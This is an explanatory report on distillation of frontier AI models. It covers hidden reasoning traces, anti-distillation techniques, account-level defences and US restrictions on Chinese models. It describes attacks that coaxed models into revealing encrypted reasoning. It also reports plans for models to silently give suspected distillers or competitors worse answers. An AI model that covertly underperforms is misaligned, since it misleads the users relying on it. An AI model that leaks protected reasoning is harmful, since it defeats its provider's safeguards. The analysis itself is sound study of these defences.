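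Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on a model that really is closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, where 10,000 replies cost $173. Nobody outside OpenAI can train a student on this model's full traces, so there is no direct measure of how much of the benefit the students kept. Compared with training on R1's traces, which are free, querying the closed model mostly added little. With a helper trained on R1's traces, Qwen scored 43.7 per cent on JEEBench, the same as after training on those traces directly. Llama scored 19.9, below the 23.8 it reached with R1's traces. Only Qwen's MATH-500 score was better, at 76.0 against 72.2.

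R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini, which makes this result less surprising. Zhang and colleagues expect invented traces to help most when the closed teacher is much stronger than any open one, as it would be for a developer trying to distill the best Claude or GPT models. Their experiment does not cover that case. It also used small student models and did not test agents on long tasks.

### Open-weight models as substitute teachers

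A developer that wants real traces can take them from an open-weight model such as R1. The developer doesn't even need to run R1, because the public data set OpenThoughts-114k contains its traces for about 114,000 questions. OpenAI has also released a family of open-weight models, gpt-oss, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies that host these models can pass on the raw trace. OpenAI says there that its own hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

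A company can encrypt the output of its next hosted model, but providers can't withdraw these traces because thousands of people already have copies of R1's parameters.

An open-weight teacher is usually weaker than the best closed one, but this may harm the student less than expected, since OpenThoughts and Olmo found that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert writes on natolambert that the best teacher is often "a smaller, surprising model", and that open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them and experiment freely. If so, losing access to Claude's traces may set a follower back only slightly in areas where open-weight models already perform well.

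An open-weight model can't write good reasoning traces for problems it can't solve, so a closed model's hidden traces are still valuable on tests such as CritPt, where American models are far ahead. Hiding traces protects a closed model's lead over the best open-weight model, but this protection weakens each time a stronger open-weight model comes out.

### Changing the words as the teacher writes

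Anti-distillation would let a provider show traces again by changing them so that they remain useful to a reader but teach a student model less. Zhang and colleagues note that nobody outside the companies knows whether today's commercial summaries are already designed to do this.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed the best-known method, antidistillation sampling, in 2025. It changes the probabilities from which the teacher picks each token. The provider doesn't know which model the distiller will train, so it uses a small model as a stand-in. It then makes a copy of the stand-in and gives it one training step in the wrong direction, which makes the copy slightly worse at, say, mathematics. In simplified form, the teacher then picks each token *y* with a probability proportional to

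*p*(*y*) · [*b*(*y*) / *a*(*y*)]^*λ*

Here *p* is the teacher's probability for the token, *a* is the stand-in's, *b* is the worsened copy's, and *λ* sets the strength of the defence. Training on tokens that are more likely under the worsened copy moves a student in the same direction as that copy.

In a made-up example, the teacher and the stand-in both give "therefore" a probability of 0.5 and "however" 0.3, while the stand-in's worsened copy gives them 0.40 and 0.36. With *λ* = 2, the weight of "therefore" falls to 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 and that of "however" rises to 0.3 × 1.2² = 0.43. The teacher is now more likely to write "however" than "therefore".

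The method also makes the teacher less accurate. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-then-Edit*, applied it to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student scored 28.4 per cent instead of 66.3. But the teacher's own score fell from 90.7 to 71.7 per cent, a loss few providers would accept.

Altered traces are also much worse to read. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) quote a trace containing "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber", and they classed about 59 per cent of the text in their altered traces as meaningless. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives examples in which the teacher answers an English question correctly but switches to another language in its reasoning. Weaker settings do less damage. At the weakest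 setting Hartman and colleagues tried on MATH, the teacher lost only 0.9 points, and a judge model's rating of the traces fell from 4.62 to 4.44 out of 5.

The method is also slow because the provider has to compute the stand-in's probabilities for every token. Judging by the running times Li and colleagues report, it takes nearly four times as long as generating the same traces normally.

### Moving or removing sentences

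A developer can also edit the reasoning trace after the teacher has finished. This leaves the answer unchanged, so the teacher loses no accuracy.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, October 2025) presents a method called PART, which removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait" from a reasoning trace and moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the steps that lead to it. In the trace about packs of 4 and 7 pens, for example, PART would delete "Wait" and move the conclusion that 17 is impossible ahead of the work on the other numbers.

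Removing "Wait" matters because of how fine-tuning works. For each token, training corrects the student's scores by an amount whose squared size is

Σᵢ *pᵢ*² + 1 − 2*pᵧ*

where *pᵢ* is the student's probability for each possible token and *pᵧ* its probability for the one the teacher wrote. If the student was certain of that token, the correction is zero. If it was certain of a different one, the correction reaches its maximum of 2. Students rarely expect "Hmm" or "Wait", so these words have a large influence on training even though they tell a reader little. Moving the conclusions forward does a different kind of harm, since the student learns to state a result before it has worked it out.

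The table shows the average score of each size of Qwen student on four benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science, after training on about 17,000 traces.

| Student's parameters | Original traces | Traces edited by PART | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 32.4 | 25.9 | 6.5 |
| 7 billion | 49.9 | 42.3 | 7.7 |
| 14 billion | 60.8 | 49.8 | 11.1 |
| 32 billion | 69.8 | 63.7 | 6.1 |

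These are real losses, but the 32-billion-parameter student still scored higher on edited traces than the 14-billion-parameter student did on the originals. A developer can therefore offset these losses by using a larger model. Collecting more traces helped less. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 43.6 after training on 114,000 edited traces, compared with 49.9 after training on 17,000 originals.

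PART adds only about 4 per cent to the computation required. Ding and colleagues asked 31 people to compare traces, and most judged the edited versions about as informative as the originals. They did not test whether people could still find errors in the edited traces. The word "Wait" can help readers find errors because it marks places where the model was uncertain.

TARS, the method of Hartman and colleagues, deletes between 5 and 30 whole sentences from a reasoning trace. Earlier research found that a few sentences in a trace have an outsized influence on everything after them, and that these are often plans, doubts or checks rather than calculations. TARS finds these sentences by measuring how strongly the model attends to each sentence when it writes later ones. It deletes expressions of uncertainty first, then plans, then self-checks.

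Hartman and colleagues first checked whether the same sentences matter to students and their teacher. On MATH, the overlap between the five sentences that mattered most to each model rose modestly after distillation, from 33 to 41 per cent. Students lost more accuracy when TARS deleted more of these sentences, and a comparison with random deletions suggested that the choice of sentences mattered.

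The teacher's accuracy stayed the same, but the traces became harder to follow. On MATH, the judge model's rating fell from 4.62 to 4.34 after 5 deletions, to 4.05 after 10 and to 2.56 after 30. On GSM8K, where the traces are short, it fell from 4.89 to 3.12 after 10 deletions and to 1.16 after 20, by which point little of the trace was left. TARS therefore can't keep traces easy to read while also strongly hindering the students' learning.

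### Rewriting the whole trace

Skeleton-guided reasoning editing (SGRE), which Li and colleagues published in July 2026, goes furthest in altering the trace. A small model reduces the finished trace to an outline of the main steps and how they depend on each other. A simple program merges neighbouring steps. The teacher then turns the outline back into prose, with instructions to leave out intermediate details, loosen the order and write in a dense, formal style.

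Li and colleagues compared SGRE with antidistillation sampling, using the same teacher and students. The scores are in per cent.

| Model and test | Normal traces | Antidistillation sampling | SGRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, GSM8K | 90.7 | 71.7 | 90.7 |
| Llama student, 3 billion parameters, GSM8K | 66.3 | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 74.2 | 38.9 | 11.2 |
| Teacher, MATH | 73.2 | 56.5 | 73.2 |
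| Llama student, 3 billion, MATH | 15.7 | 10.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion, MATH | 44.3 | 24.6 | 12.5 |

Much of the drop in the Llama student's GSM8K score came from the dense prose. Training on the bare outline lowered the score from 66.3 to 44.3, rewriting the outline as prose lowered it to 24.5, and merging steps before the rewrite lowered it to 19.0.

Li and colleagues report that SGRE reduces the naturalness of the traces by at most 6.2 per cent, whereas antidistillation sampling reduces it by 27 to 47 per cent. These ratings came from an OpenAI model that read a tenth of the traces. They are a poor guide to how much readers lose, because a text can sound natural and still be useless for checking an answer, and SGRE deliberately removes the steps a reader would need for that. Its output may be little more useful to a reader than a commercial summary, and the provider needs about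 twice as much processing time to produce it.

### What the tests leave out

Most of the students in these experiments had between 1 and 3 billion parameters. PART's students had up to 32 billion, still far fewer than the 671 billion in DeepSeek's base model. Larger students may be less affected by damaged traces. PART's largest student lost the least performance, but four sizes are too few to establish a trend. The tests also consist of short problems, mostly in mathematics, whereas Anthropic says the campaigns against Claude targeted its coding, tool use and agentic abilities.

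In the basic tests, the student also trains on all of the teacher's output, whereas a real developer cleans its data. *DeepSeek-R1* describes removing traces that mix languages, one of the faults that antidistillation sampling causes. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), dropping traces with unexpected scripts or long repetitions raised the student's accuracy by 2.6 points under antidistillation sampling and by 5.5 under another defence. Adapting the training to the altered traces instead, by giving some of the material more weight than the rest, raised accuracy a further 15.7 and 12.7 points above filtering, respectively. A defence that appears strong in the basic tests can therefore lose much of its effect once the developer responds to it.

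Edited traces are harder for distillers to counter if they look normal. Hartman and colleagues tried asking the teacher each question several times and keeping the longest reply. This helped student models against antidistillation sampling but not against TARS.

Developers can also mix teachers, getting clean traces from R1 and using the closed model only for questions that R1 can't answer. Hartman and colleagues assume that the student has no clean traces because the provider under attack won't supply any, but that assumption doesn't hold if the developer also uses R1. The experiments on PART, TARS and SGRE did not test such a mixture.

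The most important omission is probably reinforcement learning, which every serious developer applies after fine-tuning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added this stage to a test of antidistillation sampling. Students trained on altered traces did worse after fine-tuning, as intended, but after reinforcement learning, those whose traces were lightly or moderately altered performed almost as well as students with normal traces. They also did better than a student that had reinforcement learning but no teacher, so the altered traces were still worth collecting. Only heavy alteration caused lasting harm, and it made the traces so bad that they would have been of little use to readers either. Whether PART, TARS or SGRE would withstand reinforcement learning better is unknown.

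Altered traces can also do only limited harm to a careful developer, which tests its student after each round of training. If the traces make the student worse, the developer can discard them and go back to the previous version. It then loses only the money it spent on the traces and the benefit that real ones would have brought. The big drops in the SGRE table therefore overstate the harm, since no developer would keep a student that had fallen from 74 to 11 per cent. At best, altering traces does about as much against distillation as hiding them, and neither does anything against a developer that works only from the answers.

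### What honest users lose

People who want to check a model's work also need the trace. It isn't guaranteed to reflect how the model reached its answer, but it can show where the model went wrong, for example by misreading a request in its first step. When Google removed the trace from AI Studio, developers complained in large numbers. One user quoted in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* said they could no longer diagnose problems accurately. Another wrote in the *Massive Regression* thread that the trace had revealed flaws in their work that the final answer didn't mention, and that they now had to guess whether Gemini had understood them.

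Google's staff accepted much of this in the thread, conceding that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug prompts and check Gemini's assumptions. The employee who had explained the change could imagine raw traces becoming a "critical requirement" for AI systems as models do more of their work, such as using tools, during the reasoning stage, which providers were making harder to inspect.

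Anthropic also bills customers for every token of the hidden trace, whether they receive a summary of it or nothing. Customers can't check the encrypted part of a transcript for private information before sharing it, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can contain some. Anthropic's newer restrictions create extra work for developers whose software edits earlier parts of a conversation, for instance to shorten it. Anthropic accepts that such editing is often legitimate.

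Switching models is the easiest way for some users to get traces back. One developer in the Google thread wrote that DeepSeek's R1 was "now more valuable to me than gemini". Hiding the trace may deprive a Chinese developer of some training data, but it also gives American customers a reason to use Chinese models.

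## Can providers keep distillers away from their models?

Hiding reasoning traces does not protect the answers, grades and exercises a model produces, so providers also try to keep distillers off their services. Their measures include refusing to sell in certain countries, banning accounts and warning other companies about them.

### From regional restrictions to bans

Anthropic refuses to sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. This keeps out companies that obey the rule, but a company willing to break it can buy from a proxy reseller, which resells access to users the provider does not serve. US agencies call the Chinese resellers "transfer stations".

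Identity checks at sign-up make it harder to open accounts under false names. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, so it tightened verification there. This also means more paperwork for real students and new companies. But a check at sign-up can't show who is using the account a month later, or whether that person is passing on someone else's requests.

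Providers therefore also watch their traffic for signs of distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the signs from the September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI. They include accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost at once, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Some honest customers fit parts of this description, such as a company that runs automated jobs around the clock. Providers can also examine the requests themselves. Anthropic describes a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

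Detection gets harder as a campaign spreads over more accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came through about 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer could easily send.

A campaign against OpenAI in July 2026 used each account even less. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the earliest activity OpenAI found dates from 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious prompts, an average of four each, so no limit on individual accounts would have stopped them. OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it shut the campaign down. They had found a way to make the model write out encrypted reasoning from another conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that they did not break the encryption.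 The company has since fixed the flaw and tightened its sign-up controls.

Distillers plan for their accounts to be detected and banned. Just Security notes that within hours, new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned. Anthropic now bans some accounts less than two hours after a campaign starts, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. OpenAI acts against a whole network of linked accounts once it has confirmed a violation, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. In 2026, OpenAI has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, with a sharp increase over the summer. The number of bans is a poor measure of success, because an increase could reflect better detection or more attacks.

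Distillers also switch quickly when a better teacher model appears. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. So if Anthropic adds a safeguard a few weeks after a launch, its newest model is exposed until then.

Providers also share indicators, such as network addresses and timing patterns, to help detect large campaigns that look small on each service. OpenAI shared what it learned in July through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, and said that other companies' models had the same flaw. Sharing helps only the companies that take part, and the information goes out of date when distillers change accounts and addresses.

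### Resellers with mixed traffic

Anthropic says that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Mixing helps hide the distillation because a provider can't see who is behind each account.

Suppose a reseller has 2,000 accounts, each of which sends 1,000 requests a day. On each account, 950 requests come from students and programmers in Shanghai and 50 from a developer collecting training data. The developer gets 100,000 answers a day, yet 95 per cent of the traffic on every account is ordinary. If the provider bans the accounts, it also cuts off the students and programmers, who are breaking its regional rules too but aren't distilling anything. If it tries to block only the developer's requests, it has to recognise them one by one, and the NSA, CISA and FBI report that some intermediaries automatically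 obscure the data that would link requests to one customer.

The ordinary customers also pay for the network, so it would probably survive without any distillers. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* gives some idea of how much they pay, citing figures that the Russian newspaper Vedomosti took from Anthropic's stock-market filing. Anthropic may have earned $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion between January and September 2026 from users who broke its access rules, or 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. This includes unauthorised resale and use in unsupported countries such as Russia, so distillers account for only part of it. Anthropic said that finding and blocking such users takes time, during which they keep paying. It tightened its checks in August and September, and in October many Russian users lost their accounts.

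### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) that new safeguards have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. One safeguard stops new accounts from reusing encrypted reasoning if they have changed the conversation before it. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes two related limits. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read newer models' traces, and on Claude Sonnet 5.5 only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting trace.

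Anthropic also added a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic says the classifier is about as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to build biological weapons, and that it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests. This makes repeated attempts more expensive for distillers, but customers blocked by mistake can be charged too.

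Anthropic's estimate covers the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, but not the ordinary answers, grades and exercises they obtained. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of traffic, so those have probably fallen too, but Anthropic gives no percentage for them. Nobody outside the company has audited the estimate. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so if some distillers switched to a method its filters miss, the measured amount would fall even though they were collecting as much as before. Anthropic calls the evidence early and does not know how long the safeguards will hold.

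OpenAI measured how often attacks succeed rather than how much data they yield. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes automated attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Attacks that tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. For reasoning from the current request, success fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports. These are large drops, but OpenAI wrote the attacks itself, and real distillers may think of others.

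Google's defences are harder to assess because the company does not appear to have published any figure on how well they work. Just Security notes that Google's security researchers documented an increase over the preceding year in attempts to extract Gemini's capabilities.

Even if a provider completely blocked access to a model's hidden reasoning, distillers could still learn a good deal from what remained visible. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* reports an Anthropic test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. A student model trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8 per cent. The loss is substantial, but without the student's score before training, it is impossible to tell what share of the benefit the summaries preserved.

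OpenAI found an even smaller advantage in its own study, in which student models learned from a teacher model's programming and defensive security work. After fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better than the one trained only on what customers see. After further training, it stayed ahead only when run with the most computation tested, and with less, the other student did better. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit how much cyberattack capability a student acquires, but its results support that only for developers willing to spend heavily on running the student.

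These protections have side effects for customers. Developers whose software shortens long conversations by editing earlier messages may have to rewrite that software, although Anthropic offers its own tool for shortening them. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O’Shei (2026) also objects that hiding traces may keep customers from noticing a failing AI agent until it has done damage.

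### Worse answers without a warning

The September advisory recommends that American companies detect suspicious activity and share intelligence about it, as they already do. More controversially, it also recommends subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. According to Help Net Security, a provider could limit the depth of the model's reasoning, make its style inconsistent, or send the requests to a weaker model without telling the customer. The agencies reserve deliberate changes to the answers for confirmed cases in one passage, but recommend them for suspected cases in their summary.

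A provider might secretly give suspected distillers worse answers because an open refusal would alert a distiller to switch accounts, while a poor answer may end up in its training data. However, a customer flagged by mistake would also get worse answers without knowing it.

Even an accurate filter can flag many legitimate customers, because distillers send only a small share of all requests. In a made-up example, a provider receives a million requests, 1,000 of them from distillers. Its filter catches 900 of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the legitimate requests, or 999, so more than half of the flagged requests are legitimate. Customers who are blocked openly can complain or go elsewhere. But if the provider silently weakens its answers, a programmer may build faulty code into a product and blame their own instructions.

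Distillers are also more likely than honest customers to notice when a provider secretly gives them a worse model. The same advisory reports that Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures, whereas few ordinary customers would check. The agencies advise providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. That would protect published test results, but it would not help a small business that the filter mistook for a distiller.

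Anthropic announced a similar measure for a different purpose in June 2026. It said that Claude Fable 5 would become less effective, without notifying the user, when used to work on competing models. It expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic and fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Willison (2026), a software developer who quoted the announcement on his blog, believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. Anthropic said at the time that its measures against distillation would be visible to the user.

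### Releasing a model only to vetted users

A provider can avoid having to find distillers among millions of customers by not selling to the public. Anthropic has given Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, which it is extending to about 150 more in over fifteen countries. Bulk collection would be much easier to notice and trace among so few known users.

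None of the models that the advisory lists as distilled by DeepSeek or Moonshot was released only to vetted users. This is weak evidence that limited release keeps distillers away, because the lists contain errors and Mythos Preview was only months old when the agencies published them.

Releasing a model only to vetted users keeps it from distillers, but also from lawful customers who haven't been vetted. If the provider limits access for six months, a follower that wants to train on the model's answers has to wait six months, and so does a hospital or software company that wants to use it. Distillers can try again once the model is public, so limited release delays them about as long as it delays customers, unless the provider uses the time to build better safeguards.

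OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely but kept its full cyber capabilities for a small group. It warned that the wider release's safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Restricting part of a model also hinders distillation less than restricting all of it. OpenAI acknowledges that a student model trained on harmless programming and defensive security work may learn skills that also help in attacks. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. According to The Tribune, a US government centre judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model to date in cybersecurity. If Anthropic is right, safeguards against misuse did not stop Zhipu from learning a lot from the models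 it could access.

### Penalties for extraction

Technical defences make copying harder but do not prevent it. Just Security argues that they are triage, because a company that gets caught loses some accounts and can try again. It proposes penalties that escalate if the copying continues.

Just Security favours export restrictions and sanctions over criminal charges, since American courts could rarely enforce a judgment against someone in China. Under this approach, the US Commerce Department would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The president would then create a sanctions programme that could block the property of individual executives and engineers, and of the resellers that run the fraudulent accounts. The developers themselves would face full sanctions only if they continued distilling. Just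 Security accepts that China might retaliate, for example by restricting exports of critical minerals.

Zhipu's history casts doubt on how much the first step would achieve. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, yet Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to it in 17 days of June and July 2026. An export licence requirement doesn't help a provider recognise a customer who uses a reseller to hide its identity. But the department listed Zhipu for helping to modernise China's military, so Zhipu could not have got off the list just by not using Claude. Sanctions on resellers would target the problem more directly, although new resellers could replace those that closed.

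*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 none of the three companies had joined Zhipu on the list over distillation, and the executive branch had not adopted a comprehensive policy on the practice. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, a bill on extraction, in April, but it does not appear to have become law. Zhou reports that David Sacks, an influential Trump adviser on AI, has suggested that companies' own defences could make government action less urgent.

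### How much still gets through

If those defences remove 90 per cent of the reasoning traces from a very large campaign, the distiller can still have enough left to train on, though losing 99 per cent would hurt it much more. DeepSeek had 12.1 million exchanges with Claude in two weeks of July. If each had yielded a trace and the new safeguards had removed 90 to 99 per cent of them, DeepSeek would have kept between 121,000 and 1.2 million. It used about 600,000 reasoning records to fine-tune R1. DeepSeek would actually have kept fewer traces than this estimate, because many of the exchanges would not have yielded a usable one.

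OpenAI's figures imply a steeper rise in cost. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, a distiller needs about 1,850 attempts to collect 1,000 traces at a success rate of 54 per cent, and 500,000 at 0.2 per cent. The extra attempts would also expose more accounts to detection. But if the distiller found one method that worked reliably, the average success rate would be a poor guide to its costs.

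The published evidence indicates that distillers take much less hidden reasoning from Claude than they used to, and that their costs have probably risen at OpenAI as well. It doesn't show that distillation has stopped, and OpenAI was still acting against thousands of accounts a week when it published its results in November. It also doesn't show how far the safeguards have set back any Chinese model.

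Some distillers have probably moved elsewhere. Anthropic warned in October that distillers would turn to less protected services unless other companies adopted similar defences, and Reuters' source said Moonshot had turned to Google's and Meta's models. Other companies have a financial reason to delay such defences, because a less careful provider can sell the trillions of tokens that Anthropic refused to sell.

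## Which bans on foreign models exist, and what can they reach?

As of November 2026, the US restrictions on foreign models in force mostly applied to government systems and named one developer, DeepSeek. No US law stopped American companies in general from using a Chinese model.

How much a ban can achieve depends on how people use the model. When someone uses DeepSeek's phone app or API, their text goes to DeepSeek's servers in China. A company can instead download a DeepSeek model's weights and run them on its own machines or an American cloud service, in which case DeepSeek receives nothing. The company can also train the weights further, rename the derivative and build it into a product. Each of these steps makes the model harder for a government to find.

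### Bans on DeepSeek in government

The first restrictions came in January 2025, when R1 made DeepSeek famous. The Defense Information Systems Agency banned DeepSeek that month, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* lists similar steps by NASA, the Navy and the Commerce Department. Many of these measures blocked a website or an app. The Transportation Department at first had trouble finding all the web addresses it needed to block. The Agriculture Department recorded one attempt to reach DeepSeek in about five months. New York, Tennessee and Virginia restricted the use of DeepSeek by state personnel.

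Other countries acted at about the same time. On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government agencies within days, and Australia ordered its removal from federal government systems on 4 February. In South Korea, several ministries blocked the service, and DeepSeek suspended new app downloads in mid-February over privacy concerns. People who had already installed the app could keep using it, and downloads resumed in April. Throughout this period, private companies in Italy and South Korea could still run DeepSeek's published weights.

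The US defence policy law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Defense Department to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, according to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. Contractors may not use such AI in their work for the department but may use it for other customers. The department can grant waivers for purposes such as research and testing. For all other Chinese developers, the Secretary of Defense only has to "consider" issuing guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the ban as covering systems from China in general, which is broader than the statute. Another section removes DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems, according to Legis1.

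The broadest order in force, from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they have. It also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* says the secretary signed the order on 24 July 2026, but CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter to 26 June. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), and that period had ended by the time DHS made the order public on 19 October.

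The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" clearly covers a product that runs R1. It is unclear whether it also covers a model trained on R1's freely available reasoning traces, since such a model contains none of DeepSeek's parameters.

The Pentagon has also added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The listing restricts what the Pentagon can buy from these companies. Its effect on Alibaba's Qwen models is less clear, because anyone can download their weights without buying anything.

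### What Congress has proposed

In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed the broadest ban. His bill, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, would prohibit imports of AI technology developed in China and exports of American AI technology to China. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Read literally, the import ban would cover downloading Qwen. The bill does not appear to have become law.

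Most later bills concern only the government's own use. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would ban Chinese AI systems from federal agencies, according to The Independent's *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025). FedScoop reports that the bill would also create a register of such systems and a procedure for removing systems from the register.

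The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October 2026, would also cover software that relies on a restricted model. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, points out that an American company could then lose its federal customers because of the model its product uses.

Zhou also describes section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027. The Pentagon can already choose to restrict Chinese developers other than DeepSeek, and this section would require it to do so. Besides DeepSeek, the section names nine developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax. It also covers models "substantially derived" from the named developers' models through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Senate failed to open debate on its bill on 14 July and that the House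 passed its own version on 22 July. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with a Senate committee's draft.

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a broader ban in March 2026. According to Jenner & Block, the draft contract clause would have prohibited contractors from using foreign AI in their work for the agency, including any component that a non-US entity developed or controlled. That would have excluded French models as well as Chinese ones. The agency substantially revised the draft in June after industry objected, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

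The two House committees' report of 20 November makes twelve recommendations, which Congress has not enacted, according to Yeni Şafak's account of them. The committees want to ban all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. They do not call for a general ban on private use.

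Many of the other recommendations aim to show where Chinese models are running and to give companies an alternative. The committees propose standards for identifying a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and components inside a product. They also propose giving an agency a role in collecting reports of AI-related cyber incidents and creating a board to investigate the serious ones. For the alternative, they recommend a national initiative that would give developers of American open-weight models public computing power and "lawful access" to leading American models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. These developers could then legally distil the models that Chinese developers are accused of copying.

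### The Entity List and other options

The Entity List restricts what a listed company can buy, but doesn't ban its products. The Commerce Department normally refuses the export licences needed to sell to a listed company, as Tom's Hardware explains in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. An American who downloads a listed company's model isn't exporting anything to the company. Zhipu is on the list, and its GLM weights are still available to anyone.

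DeepSeek is not on the list. An interagency committee approved adding it in 2025, but the administration held back to avoid increasing tension with Beijing, according to a Reuters report published by Aaj TV, *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026).

Axios reported in July 2026 that officials had considered several ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. The Decoder summarises these options in *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. They included sanctions on the developers, official security warnings, and an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on American companies hosting Chinese models. As early as summer 2025, the Commerce Department had drafted rules to keep Chinese open models out of domestic supply chains. White House advisers who favoured lighter regulation blocked the rules, but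 supporters of restrictions regained influence after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

Of these options, the supply-chain rules could come closest to banning private use. In 2024, the Commerce Department used similar powers to ban US sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It also banned updates, without which antivirus software soon becomes useless. A downloaded model works without updates, so a similar ban would have much less effect on copies that companies already have.

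Liability for hosts would affect companies that rent access to Kimi or Qwen from an American cloud provider, but not companies that run the models on their own chips. Some customers of American hosts might switch to foreign hosts.

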